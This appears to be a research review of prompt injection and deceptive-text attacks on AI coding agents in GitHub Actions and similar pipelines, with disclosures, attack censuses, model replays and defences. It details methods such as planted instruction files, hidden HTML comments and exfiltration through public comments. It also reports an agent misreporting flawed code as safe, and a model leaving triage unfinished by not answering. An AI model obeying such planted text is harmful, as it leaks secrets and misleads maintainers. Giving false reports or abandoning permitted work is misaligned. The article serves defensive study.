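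The evidence that pressure to finish matters is weaker. Removing the deadline cut the success rate on Codex to 21.0%, but this doesn't show that urgency was decisive, because removing the official-looking branding, which has nothing to do with time, cut it to 29.0%. In another scenario, the agent had already connected two business systems and delivered all the required data when it read the false notice. It then loaded the attacker's software because the notice described this as another required step. The attacker had changed what the agent thought it had to do to finish, as in the backend attack that made an agent keep retrying.

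An agent's tendency to carry out instructions without checking them may matter more than urgency. Xu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios with the older GLM-5.1 in ZCode, compared with 67.9% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The older model checked more on its own and rejected suspicious actions more often. Xu and colleagues compared only two models here, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

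None of these explanations matters unless the agent encounters the false message in the first place:

P(harm) = P(agent encounters the message) × P(harm | agent encounters it)

Fu and colleagues designed their placement test so that the agents would almost always receive the false error. In ordinary use, the chance of receiving it depends on the user's task, the files the agent opens and the services it contacts. The 93.3% and 97.8% success rates therefore measure how often the agents acted on a false error they had received, not how often a compromised backend would harm its users.

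## How does an outsider's text reach an agent that holds secrets or write access?

When a project automatically runs an agent on new issues and pull requests, an outsider can choose when the agent reads their text by opening one. An attacker who puts a lie in a README has to wait for a developer to open the project.

### From a new issue to a privileged action

Workflow files configure jobs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, and often use ready-made components, called actions, that other people publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that runs their coding agent. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) found roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

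The job that labels new issues in OpenAI's Codex project is a good example of the path from a stranger to the project's own permissions. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe a simplified version:

1. Somebody opens an issue.
2. GitHub registers the event and starts the job. The job's settings let any user trigger the agent.
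3. The job copies the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, beside the maintainers' instructions for choosing labels.
4. The agent returns a list of labels.
5. A second job reads the list and applies the labels with the project's authority.

The first three steps only deliver the text. In the fourth, the agent may believe something false, such as that the maintainers want a particular label on every issue, but nothing in the project has changed yet. The damage happens when something acts on that belief with permissions the stranger doesn't have. In this workflow, the second job does that, and the stranger gains little more than a wrong label. If the agent held a token that could change code, the same mistake could do far more harm.

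To steal a secret, the attacker also needs a way to get it out, and a public comment is enough. Isbarov and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An agent that reviews strangers' pull requests and posts its findings can often do all three.

Wang and colleagues call the flaw agentic workflow injection and distinguish two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, the outsider's text influences an agent that has tools, and the agent does the damage itself. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences a model's answer, and an ordinary program acts on that answer. The Codex labelling job contains both patterns, as does any triage system in which an agent with tools also writes a verdict for a later program to read.

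### Following untrusted text through a workflow

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI to look for such flaws on a large scale. It reads workflow files without running them and uses taint analysis, an established technique that marks data from outsiders as tainted and tracks whether it reaches a dangerous operation.

TaintAWI needs a list of sources (Src), such as the text of an issue, a list of dangerous destinations, and a list of guards that can block the path. It turns each workflow into a graph that shows where every piece of data can go. If u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v, and A is an action that uses a language model, taint spreads by three rules:

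u ∈ Src → u is tainted

u is tainted and u ⇝ v → v is tainted

u is tainted and u ∈ Prompt(A) → everything in Output(A) is tainted

The tool reports a prompt-to-agent flaw when tainted text reaches the prompt of an action whose model has tools. It reports a prompt-to-script flaw when a tainted output reaches a step that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue.

The first two rules are standard. The third is needed because a model writes new text rather than copying its input as an ordinary program does, so a conventional analysis can't trace the input through it. TaintAWI conservatively assumes that anyone who can write in the prompt can influence the answer. When Wang and colleagues switched this rule off, the tool found only 103 of the 496 flaws they had confirmed, and none of the prompt-to-script ones.

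Finally, TaintAWI discards paths that a guard blocks, such as a check that the issue's author is a project collaborator. It does not count a prompt instruction to ignore injected instructions as a guard, because the model reads that instruction together with the attacker's text and may follow either.

### What the analysis found

Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions that were advertised as AI-assisted or that turned up in searches for such tools. A language model did most of the classification, and its labels matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the entries they checked in a sample of 100 actions. It classed 160 actions as running an agent with tools, 572 as only calling a language model, and 301 as not using one. In total, 453 actions accepted a prompt from the workflow and 371 passed a model's output to later steps, but only 21 had a setting to control who could trigger them.

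Of the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's main action and OpenAI's had such a setting. It protects a project only if the maintainers use it, and the Codex labelling job had set it to admit everyone.

The researchers then ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 projects. It found tainted paths in 881 workflows, of which 362 had an effective guard, and reported the other 519. After reviewing each report by hand, the researchers judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496, but the projects hadn't fixed them. The remaining 343 were new.

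That is slightly under 4% of the workflows. "Exploitable" here means that a stranger's text can reach a privileged step without an effective guard to stop it. Whether a current model would follow instructions in that text depends on the model and the wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths a static tool reports may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because the workflow fails when it runs.

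The consequences also vary considerably. In 78.8% of the confirmed cases, the path led to an operation that changes something on GitHub, which may be no worse than a misleading label or comment. In 61.9%, it led to a command line or another tool, where an attacker could probably do more.

Most of the flaws were in workflows whose model had no tools. Prompt-to-script flaws made up 419 of the 496 cases and prompt-to-agent flaws 103, with 26 cases in both groups. GitHub's ai-inference action, which only sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounted for 393 cases. The next step in the workflow may treat that answer as a decision, so there can be a risk even where maintainers may reasonably feel safe because the model can only write text.

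Maintainers copied some of the flaws from official examples. GitHub's template for summarising new issues inserted the model's summary directly into a command, so an attacker who could influence the summary might get part of it executed. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows TaintAWI reported still used the old version.

In Google's example for sorting issues, a program checked that the labels the model returned were valid, but not that they were for an issue the model had been asked to label. Text in one issue could therefore change the labels on another. More than 100 workflows used the example or something close to it before Google fixed it in response to the researchers' report.

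Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases for reporting, all in projects that seemed to be in use. For 102 of them, the project offered no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers formally reported the other 85, and by the time of writing maintainers had responded to 26 and accepted or fixed 24.

Wang and colleagues tried four existing scanners, and none found more than 78 of these 496 flaws. The comparison favours TaintAWI, since all 496 came from its reports. When they checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, they found 13 real flaws that TaintAWI had missed.

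### Attacks on live pipelines

A static tool can show that text reaches an agent, but seeing what the agent does requires running the workflow. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to do this. It creates a temporary project on GitHub, installs a working agent workflow, submits the attacker's issue or pull request, inspects the result and deletes the project.

The researchers tried 11 attacks on workflows that used Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Every provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. All the workflows ran without a maintainer's approval, though many projects would require it before running a job for an unknown contributor.

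The most successful attacks used instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, from unmerged pull requests. A review job often copies the pull request's version of the project onto its machine, including any instruction file the outsider has added. The harness then loads that file as if it came from the maintainers, so the agent reviews the pull request under rules written by the person who submitted it.

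Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models with text in issue or pull request descriptions and text in instruction files. Excluding attacks that only ran up the project's bill, text in the descriptions succeeded in 4 of 30 combinations of model and attack, and text in instruction files succeeded in 14 of 18. In one comparison, three Gemini models ignored a request for a secret key in all five runs when it was in a pull request description, but the attack succeeded in all five runs when the same request was in an instruction file.

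Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the harness has loaded an outsider's file, the model can't distinguish it from the owner's. But the model can still reject the file's instructions because of their content. Of the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted neither.

In one of these attacks, a clear case of workflow deception, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. It also added an instruction file claiming that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present it left the flaw out of its review and wrote that the code handled the comparisons appropriately. The attack only required Claude to treat the check as someone else's responsibility, not to run a command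 or reveal a secret.

The same attack, with small adaptations, succeeded in all five runs on GitLab, a rival code-hosting site, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Claims in the pull request description never worked on GitHub or GitLab and worked once in five runs on Hugging Face. But a request for the project's token succeeded every time on Hugging Face, even when it was in the description. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate contributors' text from the maintainers' configuration, but they didn't examine its internals.

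The live tests also showed that simulators can miss attacks that work in practice. Isbarov and colleagues ran the same 69 attack routes in three existing simulators. Of the 14 routes that worked on the real service, AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed 10, and the other two missed all 14. In some of the real attacks, the agent found a working credential that an earlier step in the job had left on the machine. The simulated machine had no such credential, so the simulator recorded the attack as a failure even though the model had obeyed the attacker.

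The researchers ran each attack only five times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, according to their confidence interval. They also changed one setting in Google's workflow so that pull requests from outsiders could reach the project's secrets, which GitHub prevents by default. The results for stolen Gemini keys therefore apply only to projects that make the same change, as some do to get automatic reviews of outside contributions. The researchers have reported the flaws to the providers, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

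### Four disclosures in 2026

Security researchers have demonstrated the same path in widely used products. Orca Security's RoguePilot attack targeted GitHub Codespaces, which gives developers ready-made workspaces in the cloud. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, Codespaces automatically passed the issue's text to Copilot, including any text hidden from human readers.

In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) attacked three agents that run in GitHub Actions. Comments and other GitHub text carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen keys.

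Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack by the security company Noma on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let teams write automated jobs in plain English. In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He demonstrated them on the companies' own projects with default settings, according to Witts's *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (2026).

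| Disclosure and target | Entry point | What the agent could reach | Demonstrated result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoguePilot: Copilot in Codespaces | Hidden text in an issue | A token that could read and change the project | Stolen token and control of the project | GitHub patched the flaw |
| Comment and Control: Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | The project's API key and token | Both posted in a comment | Anthropic blocked one command and revised its documentation |
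| Comment and Control: Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | The project's API key | Key posted in a public comment | Google added warnings to the agent's instructions |
| Comment and Control: Copilot's coding agent | Hidden text in an issue | Several access tokens | Four credentials placed in a pull request | GitHub called it a known limitation of the design |
| GitLost: GitHub Agentic Workflows | Visible text of an issue | The organisation's other projects, including private ones | A private file posted in a public comment | Not established |
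| Novee: Claude Code | An issue | The CI machine and its secrets | Code run on the CI machine | Anthropic patched the flaw |
| Novee: Gemini CLI | An issue | The CI machine and its secrets | Code run on the CI machine | Google patched the flaw |
| Novee: Codex | An issue | The instruction file for a later run | Control of the next run | Projects have to change their workflows |

The attacker's text was public in every case, and most attacks began with an issue. The agents' privileges varied more. In GitLost, the agent could read private projects only because the organisation had given it that access. The same issue would have revealed nothing private if the organisation had limited the agent to one project. Guan notes that an attack through a pull request title works only if the project has relaxed GitHub's default protection of secrets.

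Some attacks also needed a person to take part unknowingly. In RoguePilot, a developer had to open a workspace from the issue, and in the Comment and Control attack on Copilot's coding agent, somebody had to assign the issue to the agent. The other two Comment and Control attacks needed no action from a victim. In each case, the products' existing safeguards failed to prevent the theft.

Some fixes block more of the attack path than others. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub patched RoguePilot after Orca's warning. But in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan says that Google added new warnings but left the Gemini agent with the same tools, and that the attack on Claude should still work in principle with different text. Anthropic told Guan that its review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". For Novee's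 findings, ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) lists patches for Claude Code and Gemini CLI but only workflow changes for Codex.

### Which of these attacks deceived the agent?

GitLost depended on an issue that falsely appeared to be a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The agent wrongly accepted that this colleague had asked for the private file because they needed it, and that a public comment was a suitable place for it.

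PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* explains that in Novee's attack on Codex, the agent's first run wrote text from the issue into AGENTS.md, and the second run loaded that file as authoritative instructions. The second run had no obvious reason to suspect that the instructions came from a stranger. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that Meged got less from OpenAI's project than from the other two, where the attacks ran code on the machines behind the companies' own agents.

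The attack on Claude through a pull request title was closer to a bare injected command. The title contained an instruction unrelated to the review, and the agent followed it. RoguePilot and the attack on Copilot's coding agent also relied mainly on commands, but they deceived the developer too, who saw only a harmless request. Novee's attack on Gemini CLI exploited something closer to a conventional software flaw and hardly depended on what the model believed. PointGuard AI describes a settings file that could run commands before the agent's sandbox had started.

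A reviewer who sees the full text of a pull request title can recognise a command that doesn't belong there. But the GitLost issue might look normal even to a careful reader. To recognise the attack, they would also have to know that the requested file was private and that the reply would be public.

All four disclosures were demonstrations by security researchers. Noma used a public project and a private one that it had set up for the test. Meged targeted real projects, which shows that the companies' own settings were unsafe, but not that a criminal had exploited them.

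### The Cline release: a case with real victims

In February 2026, an attack reached users of the coding agent Cline. Cline distributes its command-line program through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version, 2.3.0.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the attacker's package differed from the previous release only by an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI assistant. Cline says that no malicious code reached users. The company published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the token.

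The security company StepSecurity put downloads at roughly 4,000 over the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft also noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems download packages too. Those who installed the release got OpenClaw without asking for it. Gooding, in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, considers OpenClaw a security risk because it has broad access to the user's system.

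How the attacker obtained the token is less certain. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* links the release to a prompt injection vulnerability that the researcher Adnan Khan had identified in Cline's issue-triage agent. Wang and colleagues summarise an analysis by the security company Snyk, in which an attacker used an issue to manipulate the triage agent and then tampered with the cache, a store of files that jobs keep to save time. In that account, the tampering compromised the separate job that published Cline's releases.

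If this account is right, the triage agent only had to be able to affect files that a more privileged job would later trust, and didn't need permission to publish. Maintainers who check only what an agent's own token can do would miss such a route.

The stolen token, the unauthorised release and the report of a vulnerability in the triage agent are well established. The connection between them is less certain, and Gooding's title describes the cache attack as "suspected". Even if an issue started the chain, that alone doesn't show whether the issue contained a false story meant to deceive the triage agent or simply a command.

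## How often are these attacks tried, and do they work on current models?

Security researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, so the attacks' success rates don't show how often anyone tries them on real projects. To count real attempts, Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that an agent would receive but a person viewing the page would not see.

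### Counting hidden messages on GitHub

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request opened between June and September 2026, about 95.1 million. The other 47.6 million items came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extended the search back to August 2025 and added comments.

The researchers first searched one month of text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After some filtering, they had 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. The researchers therefore looked instead for text hidden in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub never displays. These comments have many legitimate uses, such as telling people how to fill in a bug report, so most of the work was sorting them.

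| Stage of the search | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, not counting routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a fast model flagged as possible injections | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept after a second look | 13,141 |
| Items with hidden text from outside the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Items that human reviewers confirmed as aimed at an AI agent | 2,281 |

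The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. GitHub copies a project's issue template, including any hidden guidance, into each new issue, so without this check the researchers would have blamed contributors for text the project had written.

Human reviewers then examined all 5,251 remaining items, along with the surrounding project and, where relevant, its code. Human review was necessary because the stronger model had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but only 32 of those were, and it had put 11 other attacks in another category. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, including every attack, and the reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion.

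Of the 2,281 confirmed messages, 43 were attacks, or about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Two thirds of the 2,281 came from projects coordinating their own agents. Most of the rest told an agent what language or format to write in, or asked it to identify itself or leave part of a form to a human.

Nakibly and Babo also checked the READMEs of the two million most popular projects and found attacks in four, two of which were renamed copies of the other two. They found none in 250,000 READMEs from newly created projects. This fits their expectation that attackers would mostly target the maintainers' agents.

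### What the attackers wanted

In 19 of the 43 attacks, the attacker tried to steal secrets that the agent could reach, such as access tokens. In 16, the attacker tried to get the agent to do a side job, and in the other 8, the attacker tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. One account filed 11 of the 16 side-job attacks on a single day, as bait for other people's agents, so one person's scheme accounts for about a quarter of the total.

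The attackers chose their targets with some care. In 24 attacks, they addressed a specific agent that the project ran: a triage agent in 17, a CI agent in 5 and a review agent in 2. In 9 attacks, they named the agent's real tools or output fields. Nineteen attacks were on projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search software company. The Gemini CLI project alone received four attacks between March and August 2026, so the average of one in 3.3 million is a poor guide to the risk for a prominent project with a public triage agent.

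Few attackers used throwaway accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack has worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because the same services can receive real secrets, but they left out tests that were openly labelled and harmless.

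When the researchers checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. One author had edited the text, and eight items had disappeared. Seven of the eight were bait issues whose owner had deleted the projects containing them, so only one targeted project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

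The data show no clear rise in attacks. The complete four-month collection contained 15 attacks in June, including the 11 bait issues, then 5, 8 and 4 in the next three months. Over the same period, the rate of all hidden messages to agents more than doubled, mainly because more projects were using them to coordinate their own agents.

### Why the true number is higher

Nakibly and Babo describe their counts as lower bounds because they looked only for hidden text. They didn't search code, commit messages or agents' instruction files. They also saw few of the comments on GitHub, because GH Archive now captures only a small part of the site's activity. In August 2026, it held roughly 2% as many issues as their own collection. Finding no attacks in comments is weak evidence that nobody puts them there. The human reviewers also could not recover anything that the two models had wrongly discarded.

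The most important gap for workflow deception is that a search for hidden text would miss visible lies, such as the false sentence in the date-test example, the bad advice about logging and the GitLost issue.

Counting visible lies would be much harder, since someone would have to determine whether a technical claim was false and whether its author knew. Many people sincerely give bad advice in bug reports. The present method could miss even a hidden lie if it only described the bug wrongly, because the models were searching for text aimed at an AI agent.

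Nobody knows how common the less obvious forms of these attacks are. The census also doesn't show how many of the 43 known attempts worked, because the researchers couldn't see what the targeted agents did.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo gave each attack to five models to estimate whether it could work. Each model received the title and full text of the issue or pull request, with short instructions for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. It could call tools to run a command, read a file, add labels or post a comment, but these were mock-ups that only recorded the request.

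The researchers also gave every model each item with the hidden text removed. They counted an action as compliance only if the model took it with the hidden text present and not without it, since a triage agent, for instance, may add the same label as part of its normal work.

| Model | Attacks it carried out, of 43 | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer with the hidden text removed |
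|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Four of the five models carried out none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out seven in full and one in part, or 19% of the total. These were four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. It did none of the side jobs. Seven of the eight were among the 17 attacks on triage agents. This weakness matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

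The zeros don't measure whether the models completed their real tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which stopped the attack but left the issue unlabelled or the review unwritten. In six cases it still gave no answer after the researchers removed the hidden text, so something in the visible text was apparently the cause. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a project's triage could count a missing answer as a success. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better, often completing the real task and also warning about the injection.

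Each model also gave only one response per attack, so the test could detect a multi-step attack only if signs of it appeared in that response. If the 43 attacks were independent trials, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. But the attacks were not really independent, because the eleven bait issues were copies of one another. The targeted projects may also use other models, with different instructions and safeguards. Nakibly and Babo conclude only that the attacks are more than theoretical.

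### What the developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version of it with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use. The main figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which matters because a stranger can open more than one issue. The middle column shows the results for Claude Opus 5 quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

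| Model | Success within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic | Success within 15 attempts, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two columns, so the two companies' tests can't have been identical. This makes the table a poor basis for ranking Astra against the Claude models. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

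A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time, and against Opus 4.8 0.5% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5% and k = 15, this gives 7.2%, somewhat more than the 5.5% Anthropic measured for Opus 4.8. The difference suggests that the model's failures cluster in certain scenarios. An attacker who found one of those scenarios would succeed more often than the average rate.

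Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any Claude model in the table. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that it is more resistant.

For coding alone, the published rates are lower still. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's results, gives a success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker in that test adapted its messages and had 200 attempts at each scenario. VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Rates measured on one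 kind of task therefore don't carry over to another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the gap between coding and interface tasks may have at least partly closed since.

OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to invent attacks. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. The improvement is large, but OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, so the test attacks were much like those it was trained on.

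How robust the smaller GPT-5.6 models appear depends on the test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. By that measure, Luna was the most robust of the three. But on the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic found the smaller versions less robust than Sol, and in Nakibly and Babo's replay, Luna was the only model that failed.

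### Do these tests include believable lies?

OpenAI's tests may include some workflow deception attacks, but the published results don't show how models handle them. OpenAI defines its indirect attacks as malicious instructions in outside content that try to redirect the agent beyond the user's request. It describes the Gray Swan attacks as embedded instructions meant to cause harm, such as data theft or an unauthorised payment. Both descriptions fit instruction injection. An attacker can present an instruction as part of a plausible story, and people who compete to break a model probably do, but OpenAI doesn't report those attacks separately from blunt commands.

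These descriptions don't cover other forms of workflow deception, such as a forged author's name or a false statement that another team has already checked some code. A model that resists injected instructions may still be deceived by these. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted almost all instruction injections but only about half of the agent data injections. Newer models may have improved on both, but a developer who published only the first result would have badly misled readers about the second.

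Another of OpenAI's own tests supports the same conclusion. An agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to elicit bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the messages 52% of the time, although GPT-Red's indirect attacks had rarely succeeded against it. Astra never followed the messages. The messages still contained instructions, and the task was not coding, so the results are only weak evidence of how models might respond to a false account of a software project.

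### Why laboratory rates can be so much higher

False error messages from a hostile backend succeeded in 94.8% of trials in Fu and colleagues' main experiment, but most models in the replay carried out none of the attackers' instructions. Both results can be right because the two studies differed in almost every respect.

Many of the real attacks were crude. The attackers announced a system override or new instructions, often in capital letters, and then asked for something unrelated to the bug. Models have had years of training against such messages. Fu and colleagues instead returned their advice as an apparent fix for the failure the agent was investigating.

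Better attacks can succeed far more often against the same model in the same scenarios. OpenAI had human testers and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of an existing prompt injection competition. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw a similar contrast in code review, where ready-made false claims almost never worked but arguments tailored to the change usually did. A model that ignores today's attacks on GitHub may therefore do much worse once attackers put more effort into them or have a model write them.

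Fu and colleagues also used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer training probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the Long Con websites still deceived GPT-5.5 in most scenarios, which is only one generation older than Luna and Terra.

The tests also differed in length. In a full run, an agent can read a message, try something else, fail and see the message again. Some researchers also gave the agent two or three attempts and counted the attack as successful if it worked once. In the replay, each model had one chance to go wrong. However, the replay models lacked the protections of a real product, which made a clear difference in the backend attacks.

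Studies also count different things as success. Nakibly and Babo required the model to request the attacker's action. Other studies counted an attack as successful if a model named the wrong author of a comment, or if a review agent recommended a bad change. An attack can meet any of these criteria without stealing a password.

Finally, the samples were chosen differently. Researchers who want to show that a weakness exists develop an attack until it works, then measure it. Nakibly and Babo replayed every attempt they found, including some that may always have been unlikely to work.

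The evidence can't show how much each difference contributes, because no study has changed them one at a time. The most useful next experiment would be to try the laboratory attacks on the replay's five models, in full runs of the products developers use. Until someone does that, the zeros in the replay aren't evidence that a team's agent would recognize a convincing lie.

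## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Teams can't yet rely on their models to recognise a convincing lie, so they need other defences. These can try to spot suspicious text, confirm who wrote a message, check whether the writer is allowed to request a particular action, or limit the damage a deceived agent can do. Most defences also have a drawback, usually that the agent can no longer finish some legitimate tasks.

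### Spotting suspicious text

A detector reads text before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Choi and colleagues tested one such detector, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, with a GPT-5.2 agent on simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. They tried 935 instruction injections and 108 agent data injections. In an agent data injection, the model mistakes an outsider's text for trusted data. The detector caught 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections.

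Only 0.2% of instruction injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 without any added defence, which left little for the detector to prevent. Data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time without the detector and 50.0% with it. Detectors are trained to recognise the wording of injected instructions, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions, but a forged author's name contains no instruction and looks like ordinary data.

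An alignment check instead uses another model to judge, before the agent acts, whether the proposed action fits the user's request. With Meta's AlignmentCheck, 45.4% of the data injections still succeeded. The check allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one referral. An agent deceived in this way is still doing the user's task, so its actions fit the request. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and a forged record supplies the account number, the payment is what the user requested, and the check has no independent source for the correct number. User approval can fail similarly, because the explanation shown to the user may repeat the agent's mistake.

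Choi and colleagues suggest training detectors on forged records. This might help catch forgeries that follow a recognisable pattern, but it would do little about a plain false sentence in a bug report, because such filtering, as OpenAI notes, is like lie detection.

Developers can also tell the agent to be suspicious. Fu and colleagues, who attacked agents through false error messages, added a general warning to the agent's standing instructions that errors and test failures might contain misleading or unsafe advice. They then tried explicitly prohibiting actions such as reading secrets, sending data out and changing permissions. To measure how much these defences hindered useful work, they paired each attack with a legitimate request for a similar action, delivered through the same failing test.

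| Standing instructions | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.4-mini | Legitimate requests completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Legitimate requests completed, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 94.7% | 66.0% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Explicit prohibitions | 6.0% | 11.3% | 60.7% | 20.7% |

Without the general warning, 98.0% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, and adding the warning had almost no effect. The prohibitions stopped most attacks, but with them in place GPT-5.4-mini completed only about one in five legitimate requests.

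One prohibition, against long series of retries demanded by an error message, stopped every attack of that kind without blocking any legitimate requests, with either model. A demand for a hundred identical retries is odd whoever makes it. But reading a key or changing a file's permissions can be an ordinary part of development, so a rule based only on the action can't block the attack without also blocking the legitimate request.

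### Confirming who wrote the text

The attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in GitHub issues and pull requests were all in hidden HTML comments, so the simplest defence is to remove every such comment before the agent reads the page. When they did this in their replay, GPT-5.6 Luna carried out none of the 43 attacks, compared with eight when the comments were present. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the model never received the attackers' instructions.

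In the survey, 98% of the hidden messages to agents were not attacks, and many served a project's own purposes, such as coordinating its agents. Removing all hidden messages therefore disables these uses along with the attacks. One platform already strips all HTML comments before its agent sees them.

Nakibly and Babo instead recommend filtering by author, which removes hidden text from outsiders and keeps what the project's members and bots write. Their data suggest this would catch nearly all the attacks on other people's projects. Of the 30 attacks that did not come from the repository owner's account, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and the other one came from an account that no longer exists. The remaining 13 attacks came from the owner's account and included the eleven bait issues. A filter that trusts the owner would keep those, so a visitor's agent needs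 a stricter rule than the project's own agent does.

Filtering by author can also remove some of the project's own text, because a contributor counts as the author of any template text that GitHub copies into their issue or pull request. Owners, members and collaborators posted only 146 of the 345 hidden messages that restricted what agents could do. Many of the others came from templates, so a simple author filter could delete them.

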